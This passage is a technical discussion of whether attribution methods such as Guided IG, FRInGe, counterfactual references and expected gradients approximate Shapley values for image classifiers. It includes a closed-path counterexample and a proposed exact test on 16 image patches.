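The two versions also add the smoothing noise in different places. The PyTorch example adds noise of 0.5 to the normalised pixels, while in the Keras version SHAP adds it to the layer values, so the same number can mean very different amounts of smoothing.

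### Are the results closer to SHAP values?

The main tests of Guided IG, FRInGe and counterfactual references compare attribution maps with annotations or with changes in confidence. Neither comparison shows whether the attributions are closer to Shapley values.

Kapishnikov and colleagues come nearest, with a test on closed paths. They take the average attribution over all paths, which they liken to the Shapley value, as the truth. For paths that return to their starting point, this average is 0 for every pixel, because each path has a reverse that cancels it. They added up the attributions from an image to a random point, from there to another random point, and from there back to the image. Guided IG's squared error was 4 to 5 times smaller than that of integrated gradients.

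Exact Shapley values fail this test too. For f = x₁x₂, the steps from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and back to (0, 0) have the Shapley values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (−1/2, −1/2). These add up to (−1/2, 1/2) instead of (0, 0). A smaller error may indicate less noise, but it isn't evidence of better Shapley values.

Counterfactual references are a more promising repair because they lie close to the input, where integrated gradients and the Shapley value nearly agree unless the model has a kink nearby. But both then compare the patient with a healthy version of the same patient, so the result is closer to a Shapley value for that comparison, not to interventional SHAP for the original background.

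Expected gradients can match interventional SHAP exactly when applied to a hidden layer. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of its inputs, so the two methods give those inputs the same attributions, provided the straight line from reference to input is drawn between their activations in that layer. However, these attributions belong to hidden units, and translating them back to pixels brings back the original problem. The VGG16 example uses a layer too early in the network to benefit much.

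One could test directly whether a new path approximates SHAP values better by using patches instead of pixels. With 16 patches there are 65,536 combinations of input and reference, few enough to run through a network and compute exact Shapley values for one image and one reference. One could then add up each method's attributions within each patch and compare the sums with the exact values. FRInGe would need the image at the end of its own path as the reference. Agreement on 16 patches wouldn't guarantee agreement on single pixels, but a large disagreement would rule out the claim that the new path is a better approximation.
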